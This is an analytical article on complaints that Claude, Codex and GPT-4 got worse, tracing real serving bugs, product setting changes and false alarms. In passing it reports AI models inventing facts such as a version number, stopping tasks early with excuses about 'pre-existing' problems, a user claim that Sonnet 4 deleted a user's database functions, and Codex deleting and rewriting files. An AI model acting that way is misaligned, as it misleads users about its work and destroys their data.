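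**The missing best word.** To avoid nonsense, Claude's software draws the next token only from the most probable candidates, which together make up 99% or 99.9% of the probability. It first has to rank the candidates by probability, and those probabilities are spread over many chips.

In December 2024 engineers had noticed that the most probable token sometimes vanished when the temperature was set to zero, a setting at which Claude should always choose it. This happened because the model calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some of them to more precise 32-bit numbers for speed. As a result, different steps could rank different tokens first. Anthropic added a workaround.

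In late August 2025 (the postmortem gives both the 25th and the 26th), Anthropic removed the workaround and deployed new code meant to fix the rounding problem. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug in approximate top-k, a shortcut for quickly finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut should make mistakes only among the least likely candidates, but with certain models and batch sizes (the number of requests processed together), it returned completely wrong results.

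In an invented example, Claude has written "The capital of France is" and gives "Paris" a probability of 90%, "a" 6% and "located" 4%. If the software drops "Paris", it has a 60% chance of choosing "a" and a 40% chance of choosing "located". Claude might still recover by writing "a city called Paris", but a single wrong token in computer code can be harder to recover from.

This bug was also hard to reproduce. It appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether engineers had debugging tools on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

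### Why honest reports disagreed

Anthropic's routing was "sticky": once a request had gone to a wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too. Suppose 100 people each send Claude ten requests, and eight of those 1,000 requests go to a wrong server. If those eight were spread at random, about eight people would get one poor answer each and probably think little of it. With sticky routing, one person could get eight poor answers out of ten while the other 99 got none. That person could truthfully post that Claude had become useless, and the other 99 could truthfully reply that it was working perfectly.

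Exposure also depended on where people bought access. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's platform but stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. A commenter called extr, who used Claude Code through Google, had never noticed a decline and thought online complaints had exaggerated the problem. People who paid Anthropic directly had no obvious reason to suspect that extr was, in effect, using a different service.

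About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message misrouted. The commenters also disagreed about how serious this was. One called it "a huge bug", while extr replied that one bad message was "basically nothing". Both could be right about different users, but Anthropic didn't publish how many people had one misrouted message and how many had dozens.

Contradictory reports were not in themselves a sign of a bug, since users had also disagreed about Claude before any of the three bugs existed. A thread titled *Is it only me or is Claude 4 Sonnet way too dumb* was already online in late June on the forum of the programming tool Cursor. One user complained that Sonnet 4 had deleted all his functions from a database service, and another suspected that somebody had made it dumber on purpose so that people would spend more. Others replied that it was amazing.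 Anthropic staff had therefore already seen arguments like the ones they read in August.

### Why it took so long to find the cause

Anthropic says the early reports were hard to distinguish from "normal variation in user feedback". This excuse is believable up to a point. A year earlier, The Decoder's *Users claim Claude AI is getting dumber, Anthropic says it's not* reported on a popular Reddit post claiming that Claude had been dumbed down. In a reply preserved by Willison, Anthropic said that a first investigation had found no widespread issues and that it had changed neither the model nor the software serving it.

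Dissatisfaction can also grow while a model stays the same. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examined votes in which people compared two models' answers and could reject both as bad. The share of these rejections rose significantly for 17 of 18 unchanged models, and the average rise across all 18 was 1.4 percentage points a month. Anyone tracking only one of those 17 models would have concluded that it was getting worse. Subtracting the rise in votes on other unchanged models reduced the average to about 0.2 points a month.

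A similar comparison might have helped Anthropic. If complaints about Claude had risen much faster than complaints about rival products, changing expectations alone would not have explained the difference well. Forum posts are harder to interpret than votes, though, because they mix different kinds of problem. Some of the Claude 4 posts that Rahimzadeh and colleagues paraphrase say the model ignores instructions, while others are about outages, message limits or subscription prices. One post combines cut-off answers, outages and usage caps.

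Some complaints pointed to the wrong company. In *Performance Degradation*, an undated thread on Cursor's forum, a user reported that Claude had suddenly become "extremely stupid", and added that GPT-5 had also been slow and getting stuck for the past three hours. When models from two companies fail together, the most likely cause is something they share, such as Cursor itself.

Anthropic's evaluations also could not show whether the model had declined. The company admits that it relied too much on "noisy" evaluations, whose scores vary by chance, so a small real decline doesn't stand out. It has since built evaluations that better distinguish a working version from a broken one. It also promised to run them continuously on the servers that customers use, where they could catch faults that a test before release can't, such as a request going to the wrong server weeks later.

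The software engineer Mike Hearn, quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), made the more basic criticism that unit tests seemed to be missing. These tests check one small piece of code against a known right answer, which seems a more direct way to test a function that ranks numbers than grading a model's essays. But this bug depended on batch size and neighbouring operations, so a simple test could have passed while the real system failed.

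Anthropic's privacy limits on reading conversations slowed the search further. Engineers could learn from a Reddit post that something had gone wrong, but they couldn't see the conversation where it happened. The thumbs-down button and Claude Code's `/bug` command do send the conversation, so a private report could be more useful to an engineer than a popular post.

Anthropic's least excusable delay was in connecting the spike in complaints on 29 August with that day's load-balancing change. In its defence, the other bugs were also active, and it had just correctly traced complaints about Opus to one of them. Still, a list of every change made that day, including routine ones, would have been an obvious place to start.

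Timing can mislead users too. In *Claude Code Performance Degradation*, iteebz (2025) compared older and newer versions of Claude Code and blamed the growing number of automatic reminders that the harness inserted into conversations. The increase began around 22 August, which seemed to match the dates Anthropic had acknowledged. However, iteebz claimed to have compared nine versions but listed only seven, and reported no measurements of the quality of Claude's work. The reminders may have annoyed people or made Claude worse, but Anthropic traced the faults to its servers. The theory was still reasonable, because Anthropic did trace complaints to changes in the harness in 2026.

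### Could the first bug explain early August?

Until 25 August the only known fault was the misrouting of 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. That was enough to produce some genuine complaints, since Claude Code can send many requests in a day and sticky routing concentrated the misrouted requests among certain users. It probably can't explain all of the complaints.

People were complaining before the bug existed, and they had other reasons to be unhappy that summer. According to InfoQ, Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, wrote that the company had "capacity and reliability problems throughout much of July and August". GPT-5 came out on 7 August, and Willison considered it the first rival in over a year that felt truly competitive with Claude for writing code. One Hacker News user moved most of his work to GPT-5 in mid-August. Some users may have noticed Claude's ordinary mistakes more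 once they could compare it with GPT-5.

Some reports don't fit the bug well. In September a user called mh- wrote that both Sonnet and Opus had been a net negative for technical work for several weeks. Another, data-ottawa, replied that Claude had used a tool without trouble for months, but in early August had stopped recognising it unless he mentioned it. If that happened consistently, a rare routing error is an unlikely cause.

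The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints* (2025) says complaints had piled up mainly since late August, when two new bugs appeared and misrouting increased. The first bug probably caused a minority of the complaints in early August and a much larger share by the end of the month. Anthropic could test this by checking whether users who submitted feedback in early August had been routed to the wrong servers, but it has not published such a check.

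Anthropic went too far in its postmortem when it attributed the problems users reported to "infrastructure bugs alone". The only Opus 4.1 fault in the postmortem ended on 28 August, but Anthropic was still investigating reports about that model on 9 September. The customer who wrote for I Like Kill Nerds also described Opus 4.1 losing track of a 7,000-word document after 2,000 words. The later reports may have described old problems, ordinary mistakes or a fault that nobody found.

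### The Opus 3 reports

On 4 September Anthropic withdrew the code behind the missing-word bug from Haiku 3.5, its small model, where it had first observed the problem. It then noticed user reports about Opus 3, an older model, that were consistent with the same bug. On 12 September it withdrew the code from Opus 3 too. At 18:30 UTC it added Opus 3 to its incident log, and ten minutes later it announced that it had identified the root causes.

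These reports probably helped more than those of early August because engineers already knew what they were looking for. Once Anthropic had found a bug that made models choose odd words, a complaint that Opus 3 was doing so could help engineers find where else the bug was active. Earlier, the same complaint would have meant little among the many posts about Claude's decline.

The company was less certain about Sonnet 4. On 9 September it told users that this bug had affected some Sonnet 4 requests, but by 17 September it said only that the bug might have, because engineers could not reproduce it. They still withdrew the code as a precaution. If a developer can tolerate a rollback, a plausible complaint can be enough reason for one before anyone confirms the fault.

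Anthropic says it opened the wider investigation in late August because user complaints had become more frequent and persistent, and that specific examples later helped it isolate the bugs. The company had a motive to credit customers who were leaving, but the account also makes it look bad, because it means three weeks of internal checks had found nothing.

### Was Anthropic saving computing power?

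Many users believed that Anthropic had made Claude worse on purpose to save money, which Anthropic denied. According to The Decoder, some suspected deliberate throttling, and others suspected Anthropic was using a quantized model, which stores its numbers less precisely so that it costs less to run.

The suspicion had some basis. Underwood's admission shows that capacity was short, and new usage limits for Claude Code took effect on 28 August, in the worst week of the faults. In *Incident Report for Anthropic* (2025), a Hacker News thread, one commenter pointed out that the notice of 29 August said Anthropic often made changes to improve "efficiency and throughput". Willison replied that such changes were compatible with the company's promise not to alter a model without renaming it, as long as the model's answers didn't get worse. He added that Anthropic had clearly failed to prevent that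 recently.

Users who thought the decline had something to do with efficiency were partly right. Two of the three bugs involved attempts to make Claude run faster, and therefore presumably more cheaply. An optimisation produced the stray characters, and approximate top-k was a shortcut. A 29 August change to how load was distributed increased the misrouting, the third bug.

The evidence that Anthropic knowingly served worse answers is much weaker. Sending short requests to servers set up for very long ones is an unlikely way to save money. The account of the compiler bug is specific, includes code, and describes a history going back to December 2024 that would take a lot of work to invent. After finding the bug, Anthropic replaced the shortcut with the exact calculation and accepted a small loss of efficiency. Serving bugs are also common elsewhere. *Ekka* (2026) studied 70 silent errors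 in two open-source programs for running models. The most common symptom, in 43.8% of cases, was text that looked valid but scored worse on standard tests, and 19.4% of the errors came purely from numerical precision.

One commenter argued that Anthropic had cut quality when demand for Claude Code exceeded what it could serve, then restored it when customers left for OpenAI's Codex. But the risk of losing customers to Codex also gave Anthropic a good reason not to cut quality.

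The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* concluded that users had been right to say Claude had got worse. Their belief that Anthropic had made it worse on purpose was most probably wrong, but almost all the evidence about Anthropic's intent comes from the company itself.

Independent monitoring could narrow the dispute. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a cheap method that repeatedly asks a model for a single token and records the probabilities it assigns. If these shift by more than chance would explain, the provider has probably changed something. The researchers checked 189 services from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They asked some providers about the earlier ones, and two of them, Lambda and Nebius AI, declined to give details. Nebius added that it made changes regularly. The method works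 only where a provider reveals the probabilities, and it can show when a change happened but not why the provider made it or whether the answers got worse.

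## Claude's decline, March and April 2026

Six months after Anthropic repaired the faults of 2025, users were complaining about Claude again, this time mostly about Claude Code. On 23 April 2026 the company confirmed that three changes since early March had made the product worse. By then, two engineers had published an unusually detailed complaint, with counts from thousands of logged sessions. They were right that Claude Code had got worse, but their explanation was partly wrong, and they said the decline began in February, weeks before the first change that Anthropic has admitted.

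### The three changes

Claude reasons through a task before it acts, and an effort setting controls how much. In February Anthropic set the default to high for its new model, Opus 4.6. Some users then complained that Claude thought for so long that Claude Code seemed to have frozen, so on 4 March Anthropic lowered the default to medium. In the release note, it called medium effort "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness" and explained how to change the setting.

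Anthropic's own tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort, so the company knew about this before any user did, but it misjudged how much people would mind. Users soon began reporting that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the effort setting easier to see, but most people left it at medium, and anyone looking at the usage data could easily have concluded that they were content with it.

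Anthropic's postmortem gives 7 April as the date it reversed the decision, but Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists high effort as restored that day only for Team and Enterprise customers and for people who pay through the programming interface or a cloud platform. Subscribers to Pro and Max, the plans for individuals, got it back with version 2.1.117, which Anthropic released on 22 April, the day before the postmortem. For Max subscribers who kept the default settings and stayed on Opus 4.6, the reduction therefore lasted seven weeks rather than five.

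The second change, on 26 March, was meant to make it quicker and cheaper to resume a session after more than an hour away. Anthropic keeps a temporary copy of the processed conversation, called a cache, so that it doesn't have to process the same text again with every message, but the cache expires when a session is idle. Since the whole conversation then had to be processed again, Anthropic decided that Claude Code would shorten it by dropping Claude's old reasoning once. Because of a bug, Claude Code instead dropped all but the latest block of reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that it can see why it made each edit.

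Suppose a programmer works with Claude for ten turns, goes to lunch and comes back for ten more. Under the intended design, Claude would lose most of its reasoning from the morning but keep all of it from the afternoon. With the bug, by turn 20 Claude would have only the reasoning from turn 19. It could still see its earlier actions, but not the reasons for them. If the programmer sent a message while Claude was using a tool, Claude would lose even the reasoning behind its current step.

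This made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The shortened conversations also no longer matched the cached copies, so Claude had to process more text from scratch. Anthropic believes this is why some people reached their usage limits faster than expected. It fixed the bug on 10 April.

The third change was the word limits that Anthropic added to the system prompt on 16 April, when it released the wordier Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed them on 20 April, after finding the 3% drop on one evaluation. Few users could have measured a loss of that size. If Claude had been completing 80 of every 100 tasks, the drop would have left it completing 77 or 78, and someone who gave it ten tasks a day would have struggled to notice the difference.

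Public complaints probably helped uncover the word limits only indirectly. People had been complaining about Claude Code's quality since March, before the limits existed, and engineers were testing the prompt line by line because of those complaints.

### Why internal checks missed them

InfoQ wrote that Anthropic's evaluations and its staff's daily use had failed to catch any of the three issues. That is a fair description of two of them, but Anthropic's tests of medium effort did detect the loss, which the company then chose to accept.

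Many of Anthropic's staff were using a version of Claude Code built for testing new features rather than the public one. An internal experiment with message queuing made the caching bug harder to reproduce. Engineers also tested the public version, but an unrelated change in how Claude Code displayed its reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. The engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

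If the display change suppressed the bug for customers too, many people who used Claude Code from the command line may never have encountered it. Anthropic hasn't said how many sessions the bug affected. It says only that the three changes affected different groups at different times, and so looked from outside like "broad, inconsistent degradation". Someone who never left a session idle could have avoided the caching bug while a colleague encountered it regularly. The misrouting of 2025 had caused similar disagreement among honest users.

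The word limits had passed several weeks of tests that were too narrow to expose the loss, so running the same tests for longer would probably not have helped.

Anthropic had begun investigating complaints in early March but, as in 2025, at first found them hard to tell from normal variation in feedback.

### The report of 2 April

Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, filed an issue on Claude Code's GitHub page titled "Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates". *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* dates the issue to 2 April and reports that it drew more than 2,200 reactions within days. Laurenzo posted as StellarAccident, and reporters identified her from a LinkedIn post that linked to the account, according to PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*. TechRadar reported her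 statement that every senior engineer on her team had described similar experiences.

*Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), whose text Claude wrote, sets out the numbers most fully. They came from the work of Ben Vanik, Laurenzo's collaborator, who supplied the logs. The 6,852 sessions are therefore a large sample of one person's work and don't represent Claude Code's users as a whole. Vanik was also an unusual customer, who ran many Claude agents at once on compilers and graphics drivers.

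The most useful measures were ones a program could count. Claude read 6.6 files for every edit between 30 January and 12 February, and 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. The share of its edits made to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. Vanik interrupted Claude 0.9 times per 1,000 tool calls in the first period and 11.4 times in the last days of March.

He and Laurenzo concluded that Claude was thinking less. This was hard to test because Anthropic had begun hiding Claude's reasoning from the logs in early March. But each block of reasoning still carried a coded signature, and in the 7,146 blocks for which Vanik had both, the length of the signature closely tracked the length of the reasoning (a correlation of 0.971). The median block, estimated from the signatures, fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February and 600 after 12 March.

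### Weak points in the numbers

Some of the analysis is much less solid than its precise figures make it look. Claude read 21.8 files per edit in the first few days of the data and 6.3 in the following week. This 71% fall came within the period that the analysis treats as good, and it is about as large as the 70% fall that the analysis cites as evidence of decline. The kind of work Vanik was doing may affect this ratio as much as the quality of the model does.

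Vanik had also written a program that searched Claude's messages for phrases such as "should I continue?" and "good stopping point", and then made Claude carry on. It caught 173 in the 17 days after 8 March and none before, but he wrote it in response to such incidents, so the earlier zero may just mean that it wasn't running yet. The total of 173 doesn't match the breakdown by type, which adds up to 149, or the daily counts, which add up to 176. The program also counted any mention of a "pre-existing" problem as an excuse, though one Hacker News user said that Claude had correctly identified such problems in his projects.

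The most dramatic figure, an 80-fold rise in requests between February and March, is the least reliable. According to the analysis, Vanik had deliberately increased the number of agents he ran. The analysis also lists 5,608 prompts but only 1,498 requests for February. A prompt normally needs at least one request, so the February count is almost certainly incomplete, and the true increase was probably much smaller.

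There is still evidence of a decline. Interruptions, edits to unread files and visible reversals in reasoning all increased at the same time, and Laurenzo's colleagues had noticed something similar. But the size of the decline is uncertain, even for Vanik.

### Anthropic's two answers

On Monday 6 April, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied to the analysis on GitHub and posted the same reply on Hacker News as bcherny. He praised the care behind the analysis but disputed part of it. He wrote that hiding the reasoning was a "UI-only change" that affected what people saw, not how much Claude thought.

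Cherny then named two changes that could have reduced thinking. The first was adaptive thinking, which lets Claude decide how long to think at each turn. Anthropic had made it the default on 9 February. The second was the lower effort setting. He described both as February changes but dated the second to 3 March, a day earlier than the postmortem does. Either date is too late to explain a fall in late February, so only the first change could have caused it.

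Cherny told users how to raise the effort level and turn off adaptive thinking, then closed the issue. Some replied that they already used high effort and that Claude still ended tasks too quickly. He asked them to send their conversations through Claude Code's `/bug` command.

A user called JamesSwift sent several. About five hours after the first answer, Cherny wrote that he had read five of them and that every request had used high effort, so the default setting was not to blame. Claude had invented facts, including a software version number, in exactly the turns where it had done no reasoning, and was correct where it had reasoned at length. Cherny suspected that adaptive thinking was allotting too little reasoning to some turns, and said he was investigating with the team responsible for the model.

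Cherny had changed his diagnosis in an afternoon because Anthropic could compare five conversations with its own records. Vanik's logs covered far more work but couldn't show what had happened on Anthropic's servers.

The new diagnosis was also uncertain. One user reported a huge improvement after turning off adaptive thinking, but JamesSwift did the same and still got poor answers. The caching bug was also active that day. Resuming an idle session triggered it, and JamesSwift had been resuming old sessions to submit them. The bug could therefore have deleted some of the missing reasoning, although Cherny wrote that Claude had never produced it.

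### What the postmortem settled

Anthropic's postmortem supports the general complaint but not all of the claims in it.

| Claim in the GitHub report | What Anthropic has said | Where that leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude did less research and made worse edits | Users met lower intelligence, forgetfulness and odd choices of tool | Supported in outline, but nobody has independently confirmed the figures |
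| Claude was thinking less | It lowered the default effort on 4 March | Supported for March |
| The decline began in February | The postmortem starts on 4 March, but Cherny had named a change of 9 February | Open |
| The decline coincided with the hiding of Claude's reasoning | The change affected only the display | Probably a coincidence |
| Anthropic rationed thinking when its servers were busy | The programming interface and the servers behind it were unaffected | Weakly supported |

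Vanik's own data fit Anthropic's account of the hidden reasoning. The estimated length of a typical reasoning block was about 560 characters in the first days of March and 600 once Anthropic had hidden all the reasoning. Hiding it evidently did not shorten it further, but did stop users from seeing how short it had become, as Laurenzo and Vanik complained.

The evidence for rationing was that after 8 March the amount of thinking varied far more by hour of the day, but this increase depends on two hours with little data. The highest hourly median was 8.8 times the lowest, compared with 2.6 times before. The highest came from only 13 blocks of reasoning, and another hour had only 50. Without those two hours, the ratio after 8 March is also about 2.6.

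The evidence that the decline started in February is harder to dismiss. By the last week of that month, before any change described in the postmortem, the number of files read per edit had fallen about three quarters of the way to its March level. The caching bug can explain only the final week of Vanik's data, which end on 1 April, and the word limits can't explain any of it.

Adaptive thinking is an obvious possible cause of the change in February. So is Opus 4.6, which came out that month. The analysis doesn't separate sessions by model, so it may partly compare two models that behave differently. Anthropic never explained why it left adaptive thinking out of its postmortem. It may have ruled out Cherny's suspicion, or may regard the feature as working as intended.

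*Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), a blog post that an engineer updated as the affair went on, concluded that the measurements had held up better than the explanations people based on them. That seems right as a general pattern, though it seems to overrate some of the measurements.

### What logs add to a complaint

By mid-April, users were swapping anecdotes, tests and prompts to find out what had changed, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026). A post saying that Claude "feels worse" could have come from someone affected by any of the three faults, by something else or by nothing at all, so readers could only add their own opinions.

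Laurenzo's report was specific enough for others to check and dispute. It gave dates, which others could compare with release notes, and it described how to count the same things elsewhere. In *Issue*, the Hacker News thread about the report, a user called noxa, who said he had written it, told people how to examine their own logs. Cherny could name the particular inference he thought was wrong. Readers can also see the mistakes in the numbers because the analysis includes the numbers.

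Logs can also help distinguish similar complaints. *Thinking Depth Regression* describes a second GitHub report, in which Sean Swanson examined 119,866 requests to find out why usage limits were running out. In his records, all cached text lasted an hour until 5 March, but from 8 March most of it lasted five minutes. Jarred Sumner of Anthropic confirmed that the company had made this change deliberately.

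After the postmortem, the blogger decided that Swanson's explanation had been wrong and that the caching bug was the real cause. He probably conceded too much, because the bug began on 26 March, almost three weeks after the change that Swanson found and Sumner confirmed. Both the change and the bug could have used up people's limits. Anthropic's changelog also supports part of Swanson's explanation. It records a fix on 14 April for a fault that had given subscribers the five-minute cache if they had opted out of sending usage data.

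Few people can produce such reports. Vanik had months of saved sessions and spent a day on the analysis. Someone who uses Claude Code for an hour a week could have hit the same bug but had no such evidence. They could still send the conversation privately, though outsiders then can't check the complaint. In its postmortem, Anthropic thanked users for private feedback and reproducible public examples, but it didn't name Laurenzo or say which reports had led it to which fault.

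### "Gaslit"

Many users were angrier about Anthropic's response than about the faults. On 24 April Fortune (2026) reported that some felt "gaslit" and that several had cancelled their subscriptions. Ten days earlier, Fortune (2026) had asked Anthropic specific questions about the complaints, and the company declined to answer on the record.

Anthropic's early defence was that its changes were in its public changelog. This was true of the effort setting, which it had also announced in a dialog inside Claude Code, so *Thinking Depth Regression* is wrong to claim that nobody told users. But one user wrote below Cherny's first answer that he had not known about the new default until Claude's work "nosedived", and that he had lost about a day to the damage. Anthropic had also written in the release note that medium effort worked well for most tasks, without mentioning the slightly lower intelligence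 in its tests.

The defence is weak for the other changes. The changelog entries for 16 April don't mention the word limits. The entry for 10 April lists dozens of fixes but omits the one for the reasoning bug, so even a customer who read every line would not have learned that the bug had been discarding Claude's earlier reasoning for two weeks.

Cherny acknowledged two changes on the first day and a possible fault a few hours later. But he made the second admission in a Hacker News comment while the GitHub issue stayed closed, and users there asked why people who had read only the issue should have to find the comment. Another user defended him, pointing out that he had received new evidence in between and might reasonably want to confirm it before reopening the issue. That defence is fair for that afternoon but weaker for the next two weeks, when Anthropic could have said publicly that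 it was still investigating.

Closing the issue also had a practical drawback. Cherny had recommended raising the effort setting, but this could not fix the caching bug, which remained active for another four days. Someone who followed his advice and still got poor results might well have blamed their own prompts. Some users who had no trouble encouraged this by insisting that the people complaining were using the tool badly.

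LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argued that the company's silence had made speculation worse. Rajesh Jethwa, chief technology officer of the consultancy Digiterre, told LeadDev that the postmortem was constructive but had come about seven weeks after the first change. Anthropic could have explained the first two faults by 10 April, but it could not have explained all three much sooner than it did, since it introduced the last on 16 April.

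Much of the speculation was that Anthropic was making Claude worse on purpose to save computing power, an allegation that some competitors repeated. Anthropic replied in the postmortem that it never intentionally degrades its models. The company did knowingly trade some quality for speed on 4 March, but it did this by changing a setting in Claude Code, not the underlying model. Whether users accept Anthropic's reply depends on whether they see such a setting as part of the model, a distinction that means little to a programmer whose tool has got worse.

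Cost played some part in the decision, since Cherny described medium effort as a good balance of intelligence against "latency/cost". The word limits and the clearing of old reasoning would also have saved computing power. But the bug in the clearing made Claude process more text, so the bug is unlikely to have been a secret way to save it. One Hacker News user guessed on 6 April that business customers would get priority over individuals. Anthropic did restore high effort to businesses first, though it never said that a hardware shortage was the reason.

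### What Anthropic changed

Besides promising slower rollouts, Anthropic said it would run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changed Claude Code's system prompt. It also said it would keep testing prompts by removing one line at a time. Both measures directly address faults like the word limits.

To prevent another bug like the caching one, Anthropic is relying partly on automated code review. Opus 4.7 found the bug when Anthropic gave it the faulty code along with related code from other parts of the system, while Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic now plans to give its review tool access to related code too. The result is encouraging, but the engineers already knew which changes contained a bug, and they didn't publish how often the tool raises false alarms.

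Anthropic also reset all subscribers' usage limits on 23 April and promised to explain product decisions through a new X account, @ClaudeDevs, and in central threads on GitHub. It appears to have accepted users' judgment about effort, since Anthropic (2026) made high effort the default when it released Opus 4.8 in late May.

Laurenzo and Vanik's report had included two further proposals that do not appear in the postmortem's list of remedies. One was to show users how much reasoning each request received, even if the reasoning itself stayed hidden. The other was to count how often users across the service had to correct Claude with messages such as "no, keep going", so that a sudden rise would alert engineers before anyone filed a complaint.

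## False alarms, forged screenshots and organised complaint

Anthropic's faults in 2025 and 2026 were real, although the company at first could not tell complaints about them from ordinary grumbling. Other waves of complaint were false alarms, meaning that nobody found the kind of regression users claimed. In one episode, many of the screenshots shared were reportedly forged.

### The Codex inquiry

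On 15 September 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex, a new model for Codex, its rival to Claude Code. Over the following weeks, more and more users complained that Codex was performing badly. In *Codex is rapidly degrading*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user who had liked the preview of Codex now found it "almost unusable even for the smallest tasks". Others said that it kept hanging in their code editor. Some of the thread's posts may date from after those weeks.

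Tibo (2025) reported in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, written with the Codex team, that neither OpenAI staff's own use nor the main product metrics had shown a problem. The team investigated anyway because it felt it didn't understand the complaints. It announced a plan on 24 October and published its findings a week later.

The team first improved Codex's `/feedback` command so that engineers could trace a bad conversation to the exact hardware that had handled it. They were soon sorting more than 100 reports a day. OpenAI also moved all its employees to the setup that customers used and removed over 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of the software on or off. A small group spent the whole week proposing and testing possible causes.

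Most of these ideas failed. Web search hadn't made Codex worse, and neither had two months of prompt changes. Engineers found two stray newline characters in the requests that Codex sent to the model, but these made no difference. They did find several smaller problems:

| What OpenAI found | What a user might have noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Some older hardware performed slightly worse | Occasional weaker answers | Removed the hardware |
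| More sessions ran long enough for Codex to replace the conversation with a summary, and each summary lowered quality | Codex losing track of a long job | Improved the summaries and added a warning |
| A bug in sampling made Codex switch languages in mid-sentence | Korean in the middle of an English answer | Prepared a fix |
| After a failed edit, Codex sometimes deleted a file and wrote it again | A missing file, if something interrupted Codex | Promised safeguards |
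| Codex retried some slow tasks with longer and longer time limits | Long waits | Promised better models |

The language bug affected less than 0.25% of sessions. OpenAI had weaker evidence about the hardware. It ran evaluations on each type of machine, then trained a statistical model to predict whether users returned from hour to hour, which gave the evaluation results "some support".

The team found no "conclusive large issue" to explain a consistent decline, so complaints that Codex as a whole had been getting steadily worse were a false alarm. But complaints that it suddenly switched to Korean or forgot things during long sessions described real faults.

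The inquiry also missed at least one fault, according to Fitch, the developer who found it. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, he traced a regression to a version of Codex released on 1 October 2025. He reported it and its cause on 8 January 2026, ten weeks after OpenAI published its findings. Programs that Codex started could receive different settings from those in the user's own terminal, and would then fall back to another way of working. Fitch wrote that this happened only on computers set up in certain ways and produced no obvious error message.

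OpenAI had tested every version since 0.40, which should include the faulty one, 0.43. Its test machines presumably lacked the setup that triggered the bug. A fault limited to certain computers can't explain a general decline, but it could explain why some users insisted something was wrong after OpenAI had looked and found little.

### The medical-advice rumour

While the Codex team was investigating, a rumour spread that ChatGPT would no longer answer medical or legal questions. Fact Crescendo's *ChatGPT Did Not Stop Giving Health or Legal Advice* (2025) found posts on Facebook and Instagram that offered screenshots of "blocked queries" as proof. The Post Millennial published the claim as news. Some lawyers celebrated, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025).

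The rumour came from a real document, the new usage policies OpenAI issued on 29 October. They barred people from using its services for "tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice" unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. Anyone who read only that line could reasonably have thought it was a ban.

But the rule was old. KnowTechie compared it with the earlier wording, which had warned against offering "tailored legal, medical/health, or financial advice" without a qualified person involved. OpenAI wrote in its change log that the update was meant to create one set of policies for all its products. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's health work, wrote that ChatGPT had never been a substitute for professional advice but would keep helping people understand legal and health information. The company said the model's behaviour had not changed, according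 to The Decoder's *ChatGPT’s behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same*.

OpenAI had an interest in denying the rumour, but anyone could check the denial by asking ChatGPT a legal question. Bloomberg Government reported in mid-November that ChatGPT would still draft a contract.

The policy and the denial are consistent, because the policy governs what customers may do and the denial concerned how ChatGPT answers. The distinction is a little convenient for OpenAI, since a person who had ChatGPT write a contract without consulting a lawyer was arguably breaking its rules, even though ChatGPT would write it. Lawyers interviewed by Bloomberg Government saw the clause as a way of shifting liability to users. One of them, Oliver Roberts, said OpenAI might even countersue a user who accused it of malpractice.

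OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, narrow the prohibition to "building or offering AI tools that provide others with tailored advice" that requires a licence. The rule no longer seems to cover somebody asking about their own rash.

The screenshots of blocked queries may have been genuine, since chatbots do refuse some questions. But to show that OpenAI had introduced a ban, someone would have needed answers to the same questions from before 29 October and refusals from after it.

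### Was GPT-4 getting worse in 2023?

Researchers made such a comparison in 2023, during an earlier dispute over GPT-4. DailyAI reported that thousands of people on Twitter, Reddit and Y Combinator's forum were calling the model "lazy" and "forgetful", and that one post about it had 5.4 million views. Many suspected that OpenAI had made the model worse to save money. OpenAI denied this, and some users took the denial as gaslighting. Claude Code users accused Anthropic of the same thing three years later.

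Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, seemed to prove the users right. OpenAI still offered developers the March and June versions of GPT-4, so the researchers could put the same questions to both. These are some of the results from the revised version of their study:

| Test | March | June | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% | The June version ignored the request to reason step by step |
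| Write code that passes its tests exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% | The June version put formatting marks around its code |
| The same code with the extra text removed | 52% | 70% | The code itself had improved |
| Give a yes or no in square brackets, as instructed | 99.5% | 0.5% | The June version capitalised the answer |
| Answer questions that need several facts, through a search program | 1.2% | 37.8% | The March version often missed the format that the program required |
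| Pass questions from a US medical exam | 86.6% | 82.4% | 12.2% of the answers differed |

The largest drops were mostly about formatting. The June version put its yes-or-no answer in brackets, but it wrote "Yes" where the researchers wanted "yes". Its code was better than before once the marks around it were removed.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, argued that people had confused behaviour with capability. A model acquires its abilities in pre-training, which takes months and costs too much to repeat. Developers then use fine-tuning, which is cheap enough to do regularly, to adjust how the model answers. Fine-tuning can hide an ability without destroying it, so a worse answer to one prompt doesn't prove that the model has lost the ability.

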